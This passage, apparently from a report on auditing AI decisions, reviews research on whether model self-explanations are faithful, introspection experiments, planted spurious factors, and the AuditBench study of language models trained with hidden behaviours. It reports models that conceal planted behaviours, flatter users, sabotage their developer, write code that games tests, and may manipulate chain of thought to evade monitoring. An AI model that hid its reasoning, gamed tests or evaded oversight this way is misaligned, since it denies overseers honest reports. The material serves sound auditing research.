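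The researchers then trained the models to write text that agreed with the probe. With the best training method for each task and model, the score rose by 25.5% on average, and accuracy barely fell. What the models learned varied by task. In one analysis of Qwen3 on the hint questions, the most common change was that the model stopped attributing its answers to hints it hadn't used, which removes false explanations but doesn't reveal factors the model left out.

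In multiplication, training changed the calculation to fit the description. Among the answers that improved in this way, altering a written number affected the result 29% of the time before training and 72% afterwards. This suits a developer who wants a model that works as its text describes. But an investigator who retrains a bank's model this way could end up with an accurate account of the retrained model rather than of the one that refused the applicant.

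All three models in these experiments are small by current standards, and larger ones may not give more honest explanations. Hong and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, which states that the model may be better than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, at manipulating its chain of thought to evade monitoring while pursuing a hidden task.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

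When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation looked different from its internal calculation. The explanation described the method people learn, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) use an attribution graph to trace how a model reaches its output. They approximate the model with a more readable version made of labelled features, then draw the features active on one prompt as points, with lines showing which features affect which others. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by suppressing or swapping features in that model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

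According to Barez and colleagues' account of the addition example, the graph contained some features that calculate and others that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. The model's explanation left out the lookup, probably because its training text included many explanations of how to carry the 1 but no description of how this particular network adds.

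The same researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem and hinted that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps that ended in 4, but the internal tracing indicated that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it would lead to 4. Someone checking only whether each step followed from the last might have thought the model had solved the problem.

Such tracing isn't yet reliable enough to check explanations in general. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small part of what the model does. The addition example is good evidence that an explanation can describe the wrong method, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

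### Asking a model to predict its own decisions

An investigator can ask the model what it would have decided if a refused applicant's income had been £10,000 higher, instead of asking why it refused the applicant. She can then run the altered application to check the prediction. Because the prediction is either right or wrong, she doesn't have to judge whether an explanation mentions income prominently enough.

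In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions that ended with a suggested answer. They asked the model whether its answer would change without the suggestion, and what the new answer would be. They chose the questions so that about half of the answers would change. Without training on this task, the model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. When the answer did change, the model named the new one correctly in 10.3% of cases.

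The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3 on examples of the right predictions. To find out whether a model has an advantage in explaining itself, they gave the same training to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to predict Qwen3's answers:

| Explaining Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing the hint | Effect of altering activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
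| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures are the shares of predictions that were right about both whether the output changed and what it became. The last column comes from activation patching. For example, the researchers copied an activation from a sentence about Rome into one about Paris, and the model had to predict whether it would still name France. (The untrained scores look worse than they should. A model that always predicted no change and repeated its current answer would be right about half the time, so some of these failures may come from badly formatted replies.)

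Training clearly helped, and it helped Qwen3 more than Llama. This suggests that a model can use information about itself that an outsider lacks. But Qwen3 can also do well on the hint task simply by ignoring the hint, working out its own answer to the question, and reporting that. The trained copy still shares most of its abilities with the original, so the two will usually agree. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, make this point about earlier work by Binder and colleagues, who had found that models trained to predict their own responses did so better than other models could. A model can predict its answer correctly by simulating itself, without revealing anything about why it gave that answer.

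Another result suggests that an explainer model's similarity to the model it explains matters more than whether the two are identical. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe what sort of text activates a given feature inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions scored 76.2 out of 100. An earlier version, Llama-3-8B, scored 77.0, and a version that Meta had trained to follow instructions scored 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A Llama with 70 billion weights scored 74.1 after they aligned its activations with the smaller model's, but only 63.9 without that step. So if a bank's model doesn't produce explanations, or its explanations look suspect, a closely related model might explain it nearly as well.

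An investigator who can run the altered case should do so rather than rely on the model's prediction. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high. Predictions are more useful when there are too many altered cases to run, because she can test the ones where the model predicts a change. She should also test a sample of the others, since the untrained Qwen3 missed nearly all the changes.

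### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett and colleagues asked models how heavily they weigh each factor in a decision. To check the answers, the researchers had to know the correct weights in advance, so they first trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. A character called Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher total:

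score = ω₁ × attribute 1 + ω₂ × attribute 2 + … + ω₅ × attribute 5

A character with a weight of 80 for natural light and −40 for ceiling height would like bright rooms with low ceilings. In training, the models saw 50 of each character's choices but never the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice and report the weights instead of deciding.

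The correlation between the reported and the measured weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. It was only 0.10 and −0.01 for versions without the training on choices, so the trained models weren't just guessing the weights from common sense. They also couldn't have worked out the weights by rereading their choices, because they made those choices in other conversations.

Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations between stated and measured weights rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The researchers also tested 100 new characters whose preferences they had not trained into the models, so the models relied on their existing assumptions about what such people would want. For these characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. Squaring a correlation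 gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for, so in GPT-4o this share rose from about 21% to 50%. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

This is probably the best evidence that a model's account of its decisions can be useful. It is quantitative, the researchers measured the true weights from behaviour, and the training carried over to decisions it hadn't covered. The evidence for those new decisions is a little weaker than for the random weights, because the model could again guess its weights from common sense. Most people prefer a larger flat, so a model could report a positive weight for floor area on that basis alone.

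Plunkett and colleagues also say they didn't test whether the models introspect. Training a model to choose dark rooms may also make it more likely to write that it likes dark rooms, even if it never examines how it chooses. This may not matter much to an investigator as long as the reports stay accurate, but it could matter if later training changed the model's choices without changing its descriptions of them.

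A more serious limitation for finding unknown factors is that the prompt listed the five attributes. A bank's model might report sensible weights for income, debt and employment but leave out religion if nobody listed it. Models could be fairly good at reporting a factor when asked about it, which Plunkett and colleagues tested, and bad at mentioning one unprompted, which the hint experiments tested. An investigator who suspects a particular factor should therefore ask about it by name.

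### Putting words in the model's mouth

People sometimes defend choices they never made. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) mentions experiments in which participants failed to notice that someone had swapped the outcome of their choice. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by inserting text into its side of the conversation and then asking the model about it.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, combined this trick with a change to the model's activations. In one example, Lindsey made a model's response consist of the word "bread", which had nothing to do with the conversation. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. Lindsey then reran the conversation, adding the direction for "bread" to the activations before the word appeared. This time the model accepted the word as intentional. The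 effect was clearest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

The visible text was the same both times, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. Lindsey concludes that the model uses those activations to judge whether it meant to produce the word. A less impressive explanation is that the added direction made bread seem relevant to the whole conversation, and so a more natural thing to have said.

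An auditor could try the first half of this experiment on the bank's model without white-box access. She shows the model an application it approved, with a made-up record of refusal, and asks why it refused. If it explains the false refusal as fluently as its real ones, its explanations probably depend more on the decision it has to justify than on whatever produced it.

In other experiments, Lindsey added a concept to the activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Models could sometimes tell that something was there, and sometimes name it. Ferrara reports that the production models gave no false alarms in 100 runs with no added concept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates without false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training, which turn a model into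 an assistant.

But Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an added concept even when they couldn't reliably name it. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". If a model reported an odd influence on its decision but failed to identify it as a postcode, an investigator would at least have a reason to look further.

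### Access or leakage

Suppose a researcher adds the concept of bread to a model's activations, and the model writes that it notices a thought about bread. The model may have detected the concept, but the addition also makes it more likely to write about bread in any context, including in reply to a question about its thoughts. Ferrara calls this effect first-order leakage. Second-order access would require one part of the model's computation to read the state of another and report on it.

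Ferrara suggests separating the two by making the alteration weaker and weaker. If the model still reports a change when its ordinary output is no longer affected, leakage can't easily explain the report. The share due to leakage is

λ = 1 − m₀/m

Here m is the rate at which the model reports a change in altered runs minus the rate in unaltered runs, and m₀ is the same difference when the alteration barely affects the output. If m is 30 percentage points and m₀ is 6, then λ is 1 − 6/30, or 80%, and only the remaining 20% could come from access.

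Ferrara tested eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. He altered the activations at a middle layer while a model processed an ordinary test question, then asked it whether its computation had changed. For comparison, he asked the same question in runs where he altered nothing and in runs where he added a random disturbance. He also gave the visible text to an unaltered copy of the model, since anything the copy could work out from the text wouldn't count as access to the model's own computation.

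None of the models detected the alterations better than chance, so there was no detection to divide into leakage and access. The most precise figures come from 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The probability that an altered run produced a stronger report of change than an unaltered one was about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5.

The information was available inside the models, however. A probe on the same layer distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones 95.8% of the time in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and at later layers it made no errors on 48 test cases. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen to report such changes. It was right in all 100 altered runs and all 100 unaltered ones, with alterations that weren't in its training data. The original Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but it gave lower confidence when something had. Its confidence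 distinguished the two kinds of run with a probability of 0.647. Asking for a confidence rating as well as a yes or no may therefore reveal information that the yes or no leaves out.

The study is good evidence against taking these models' statements about their own processing at face value. It doesn't refute Lindsey, who used much larger models and added meaningful concepts, whereas Ferrara mostly tested whether a model would detect a disturbance with no particular meaning. The eight-model comparison was also small, with only 508 usable pairs, so it could have missed a modest ability in one of the other six models.

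Neither set of experiments directly tests what the bank's applicant wants to know. A model could detect every artificial disturbance and still leave her postcode out of its reasons. It could also report its decision weights fairly accurately, as GPT-4o did after training, without detecting any of the disturbances. That is possible because weights it applies in thousands of choices have had far more chance to shape what it writes about them than a new disturbance has.

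## Testing the methods on models with planted factors

Suppose one method gives the postcode a high score in a bank's model and another gives it zero. Investigators can't tell whether either is right, because they don't know the model's true factors. To test a method, researchers need a model whose factors they already know. They can train a network to imitate a formula they wrote, or plant a factor by altering the training data. They then apply the method, or give the model to people who don't know the factors, and count how often the answer is right.

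Planting a factor doesn't always work, since a network may not learn to use a tag on its training pictures if something else is easier to learn. Researchers therefore have to confirm that the trained model relies on the factor, usually with a paired input test.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagined an engineer who receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the picture. The researchers wanted to know whether explanation methods would help her discover this.

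The researchers used X-rays of knees, photographs of ten dog breeds, and X-rays of hands, which a model had to sort into five stages of development. To plant a factor in a model, they altered the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, they put a tag reading "MGH" on the pictures of children before puberty. In other versions, they added a pair of vertical stripes or blurred the background. None of these changes has a medical connection to a child's age, so a model that uses one has learned a spurious factor.

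To check the planting, they took pictures without the signal that the model had assigned to some other class, added the signal, and ran the model again:

reliance score = share of these pictures that the model now assigns to the planted class

A model counted as affected if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

They then made three comparisons between attribution maps. "Known signal" compares an affected model's map of a picture containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal, so a high value is good. "Cause for concern" compares the maps that an affected and a normal model produce for a picture without the signal. A high value here is bad, because the engineer would see nothing unusual. "False alarm" compares the two models' maps of a picture that does contain the signal. A high value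 is bad here too, because the normal model looks as guilty as the affected one. On the similarity scale the researchers used, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. For the hand X-rays, the averages were:

| Signal and comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
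| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The maps of affected models highlighted the tag but barely showed the blur. Maps of models that ignored the tag also highlighted it. In the dog photographs, the gradient map of a normal model had a similarity of 0.76 to the ideal tag map, compared with 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model she had. The measure may exaggerate the problem somewhat, since an ideal tag map is mostly blank and will resemble any other map with large blank areas.

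Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a signal the engineer doesn't know about. The cause-for-concern figure for guided backpropagation supports this directly. The other three methods had low figures, so their maps of untagged pictures differed between affected and normal models. That difference still wouldn't help the engineer much, because she has only one model and nothing to compare its maps with, and a map of an untagged hand can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Two normal models trained with different random seeds might also produce maps that differ this much.

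The researchers tried two other kinds of explanation. In TCAV, the user collects pictures that share a concept, such as a tag, and the method measures how a model's score for a class changes when its activations move towards that concept. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, and it raised no false alarms, but it missed the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, the results for affected and normal models didn't differ significantly. An automatic version cuts pictures into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the pictures tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

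The last method ranks the training pictures by their influence on a decision. For a tagged picture, the top of an affected model's list contained more tagged pictures, so an engineer who started from one could have noticed the pattern. But one common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked pictures that belong to the right class, went up in the affected models, probably because the tagged training pictures all came from one class. An engineer who used that measure would have trusted the defective model more.

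All these methods worked best when the user already suspected the factor. But a user who suspects the tag can test for it without them, by pasting it onto some pictures and counting how many of the model's answers change. The researchers used the same test to establish whether the model relied on the tag.

Attribution can still reveal an unsuspected factor if it is visible and appears in the pictures people inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues hadn't suspected the copyright tag, for example, but it appeared in their maps of horse photographs. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested a similarly favourable case, with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the shortcut. Most of the 15 attribution methods emphasised the background. The similarity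 to an ideal map was between 0.78 and 0.98, but the researchers had built the ideal map partly from each method's own map of the empty background. Against a plain outline of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.08.

In the same tests, the maps could not show that a model had been trained on some wrong labels. The researchers gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and compared the maps of those pictures with maps from a model trained on the correct labels. The two sets looked alike, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99.

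### What people did with the explanations

A map can be correct without changing anyone's mind. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and told the others nothing. The median ratings were:

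| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Affected model, no warning | Affected model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When participants weren't warned, all three kinds of explanation lowered their rating of the affected model from 4 to 3. Since 3 is the middle of the scale, they had become more cautious but weren't rejecting the model. The lists of training pictures lowered the rating of the normal model by just as much, which suggests that they made people suspicious of both models. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the affected model.

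The 2020 study had a similar result with 54 people. Most of those who saw maps of the model that relied on backgrounds reported that the map did not highlight the part they expected. Some still recommended the model, and the median ratings were 2 or 3, depending on the method. Participants rejected other defective models much more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Checking predictions is a poor way to catch a model with a shortcut, since its predictions look right as long as the shortcut holds. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might depend less on predictions in a task that is less familiar to them than identifying dogs.

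### Formulas with exact answers

With a formula, researchers can calculate the right answer for every single input. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, generated random formulas with three to ten yes-or-no variables and trained a network to reproduce each one with 100% accuracy. They then calculated each variable's degree of responsibility for the output:

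responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before changing this one makes a difference. If a variable can never make a difference, its responsibility is zero. For the applicant to loan Model B with a high income and a high postcode, changing either factor makes a difference only once the other is low, so k is 1 and each factor has a responsibility of one half. This is close to the definition of reliance used for the loan models, except that it assigns each factor a number.

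The researchers compared these values with the scores from each attribution method, using a measure of divergence that is zero for a perfect match. For formulas with ten variables, the averages were:

| Method | Formulas with only "and" and "or" | Formulas that also allow "not" and "exactly one of" |
|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
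| KernelSHAP, an approximation | 0.206 | 0.303 |

The second column is harder because a variable may raise the output in one context and lower it in another. The earlier model approves only applicants whose income and postcode don't match. For an applicant who is high on both, each factor has a responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of zero.

The researchers designed B-ReX themselves to estimate responsibility, so it unsurprisingly did well on a test that defines the right answer as responsibility. Shapley values have a different task, which is to divide up the model's output. An earlier test by Tritscher and colleagues counted a variable as relevant only if it was decisive, and Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues objected that this gives no credit to either of two redundant factors. Researchers can therefore disagree about the correct importance scores even when they know a model's rule completely.

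A network that has learned the formula perfectly gives the right output for every combination of yes and no. But gradients measure how the network behaves between yes and no, where the formula has no answer and researchers can't use it to check the network. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues suggest that the gradients may partly reflect how the network happened to handle those in-between values. A gradient score could therefore describe the network accurately even if it is wrong about the formula.

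### Fifty-six language models with something to hide

Planting a hidden behaviour in a chatbot is harder than planting a tag. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user, while others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treat everyone else normally. Others invent citations about AI safety, favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, or write code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

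The researchers trained half of the models on example conversations that showed the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models' answers rarely reveal the behaviour when someone asks about it, and half the models in each group are especially resistant to such questions. In tests of 50 scenarios per model, every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

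The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran this 16 times for each model in each of 13 set-ups, or 896 investigations per set-up. Some of the results were:

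| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply that someone else began, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
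| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools make the model write something other than a normal reply. In their successful versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at once, ran them all and returned the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same tools were no better than conversation.

These averages combine very different results for different models. Completing raw text succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of the models trained on documents, but it helped much less with those trained on conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that this tool matches the format of the training documents. A model trained on thousands of invented reports about its own behaviour may well generate another one, so the way the researchers planted the behaviours probably explains part of the 58%. The most resistant models trained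 on conversations were the hardest to investigate, with an average success rate of 22.2%. For those models, no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse.

Five of the tools used the model's internal activity: two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which shows what words the model would predict partway through its layers. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the less resistant models trained on documents. They changed it by less than one point on the less resistant models trained on conversations, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the more resistant models.

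The tools made a large difference in individual cases. One model is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific laws. When testing its less resistant version trained on documents, the investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs with conversation alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with activation oracles. With two of the tools that use generated prompts, it did so in 15.

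An investigator can make nine wrong guesses in this test without penalty, so the success rates don't measure false alarms. False alarms would matter a great deal to a regulator who had to follow up all ten guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models for comparison. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and didn't accuse either of the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would raise a false alarm.

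### When the evidence doesn't reach the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. They applied each tool to a model and had a language model judge whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did little to raise the investigator's success rate. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had a tool for making the model complete raw text, it never used the tool. Some behaviours came up reliably when the helper wrote the prompts for this tool, but the investigator found them in only about 15% of runs when it had to write its own prompts.

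Other tools misled the investigator. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed up the false confessions. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern opportunities for sabotage. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Petri raised the number of runs in which the investigator identified models that give in to users who are wrong from 17 to 41 out of 64, but lowered the number for models with strong views on animal welfare from 60 to 37.

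In a third kind of case, the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but never checked whether the model was writing its answers to fit the tests. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this plainly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

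Similarly, the people in the 2020 dog-breed study saw that the map highlighted the wrong part of the picture and still weren't sure what to do about the model. It is easier to recognise evidence for a hypothesis one already has than to think of the hypothesis. Demonstrations of a method by people who know the answer are therefore rather weak evidence that it will work for someone who doesn't.

Some of the gap may come from the investigator, Haiku 4.5, which is a fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of helper may matter less as agents improve.

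### Is access to inputs and outputs enough?

AuditBench's best results came from tools that need only inputs and outputs, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues' 2024 argument that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. One of their reasons is that a model may misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it. With white-box access, she can use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, or retrain the model slightly to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. If she also has the training data and documents, she can trace a fault to a decision the developer made. Casper and colleagues also worry that a developer who knows which inputs an auditor will try can correct the outputs for those inputs without fixing the underlying problem.

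AuditBench tested few of these advantages. The investigator couldn't retrain a model, search with gradients or read the training data. It also had little control over most of the internal tools. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracles and the logit lens returned results for the same 50 general prompts, so the investigator couldn't apply them to a suspicious conversation of its own. The prompt-writing helper accepted hints about what to look for, so the comparison is partly between fixed tools and flexible ones.

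Black-box access was not sufficient either. The best tool still missed the behaviour in 42% of investigations, and none of the tools did well on the hardest models. The investigator also had more access than "black-box" suggests. Someone typing into a public chat window usually can't make the model complete raw text or write the user's side of the conversation. Ordinary conversation, which is closer to what most outsiders have, succeeded 35.5% of the time.

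AuditBench is evidence that looking inside a model does not necessarily make an audit better. An auditor with the weights can still use every black-box tool, so in principle the extra access can't make her worse off, but in practice she can lose time and follow false leads because of it. An audit report should therefore state what access the auditor had, which tools she used, and how well those tools work on models with known answers.

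Earlier contests with human investigators had mixed results too. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it, using methods including sparse autoencoders and analysis of the training data. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the teams succeeded. They also cite a contest by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

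*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access, but doesn't settle when they need more. On AuditBench, whether they needed more depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, which an outside auditor may not know.

### How realistic the planted factors are

Planted factors tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones. In the 2022 image study, the researchers kept only models that relied on the signal almost always or hardly ever. They would have excluded a model that followed the signal 40% of the time, though real models may well behave like that. DeGrave and colleagues' chest X-ray networks had several redundant shortcuts, so each one may have had only a small effect. A method that detects a planted signal could easily miss a shortcut like these.

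Using planted behaviours to test methods on language models may favour the internal tools. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that training a model on a narrow topic leaves small, readable traces in its activations. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely and be harder to read. In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than natural ones, because the researchers trained these models not to reveal them. Probably nobody trained Claude Sonnet 4 to hide its preference for loan applicants from minority religions, but that preference was so small that an investigator who held a few dozen conversations would have had almost no chance of noticing it.

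Researchers can also plant factors they didn't intend to. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from the first version of AuditBench and found that in about a fifth of them, the model had also written the user's next message. They traced this to an error in the training data, retrained the affected models and reran all the experiments. The corrected models still have minor oddities, such as inventing facts about themselves, and they may have kept some habits of the original Llama. An investigator who correctly reports one of these traits is still marked as having guessed wrong.

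AuditBench is also limited in what it can tell someone investigating a bank, because it focuses on what a model does, whereas a refused applicant wants to know which part of her application led to the refusal. The model that flatters everybody does so whatever the input, so its flattery doesn't rely on any factor. The model that praises Anthropic's researchers does rely on a factor, who the user claims to be, which makes it much more like a lender that treats people differently according to their religion or postcode.

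The investigator reliably found the flattery through conversation alone, but conversation rarely exposed the preference for Anthropic's researchers, and none of the internal tools helped. A tool that had the model write the users' messages worked better, because some of the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic. The investigator could then present itself as an employee of different companies and compare the replies, which is a paired input test. It found the preference this way in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Both were less resistant models, and the preference is only one of the 14 behaviours, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tools would find hidden factors in general.
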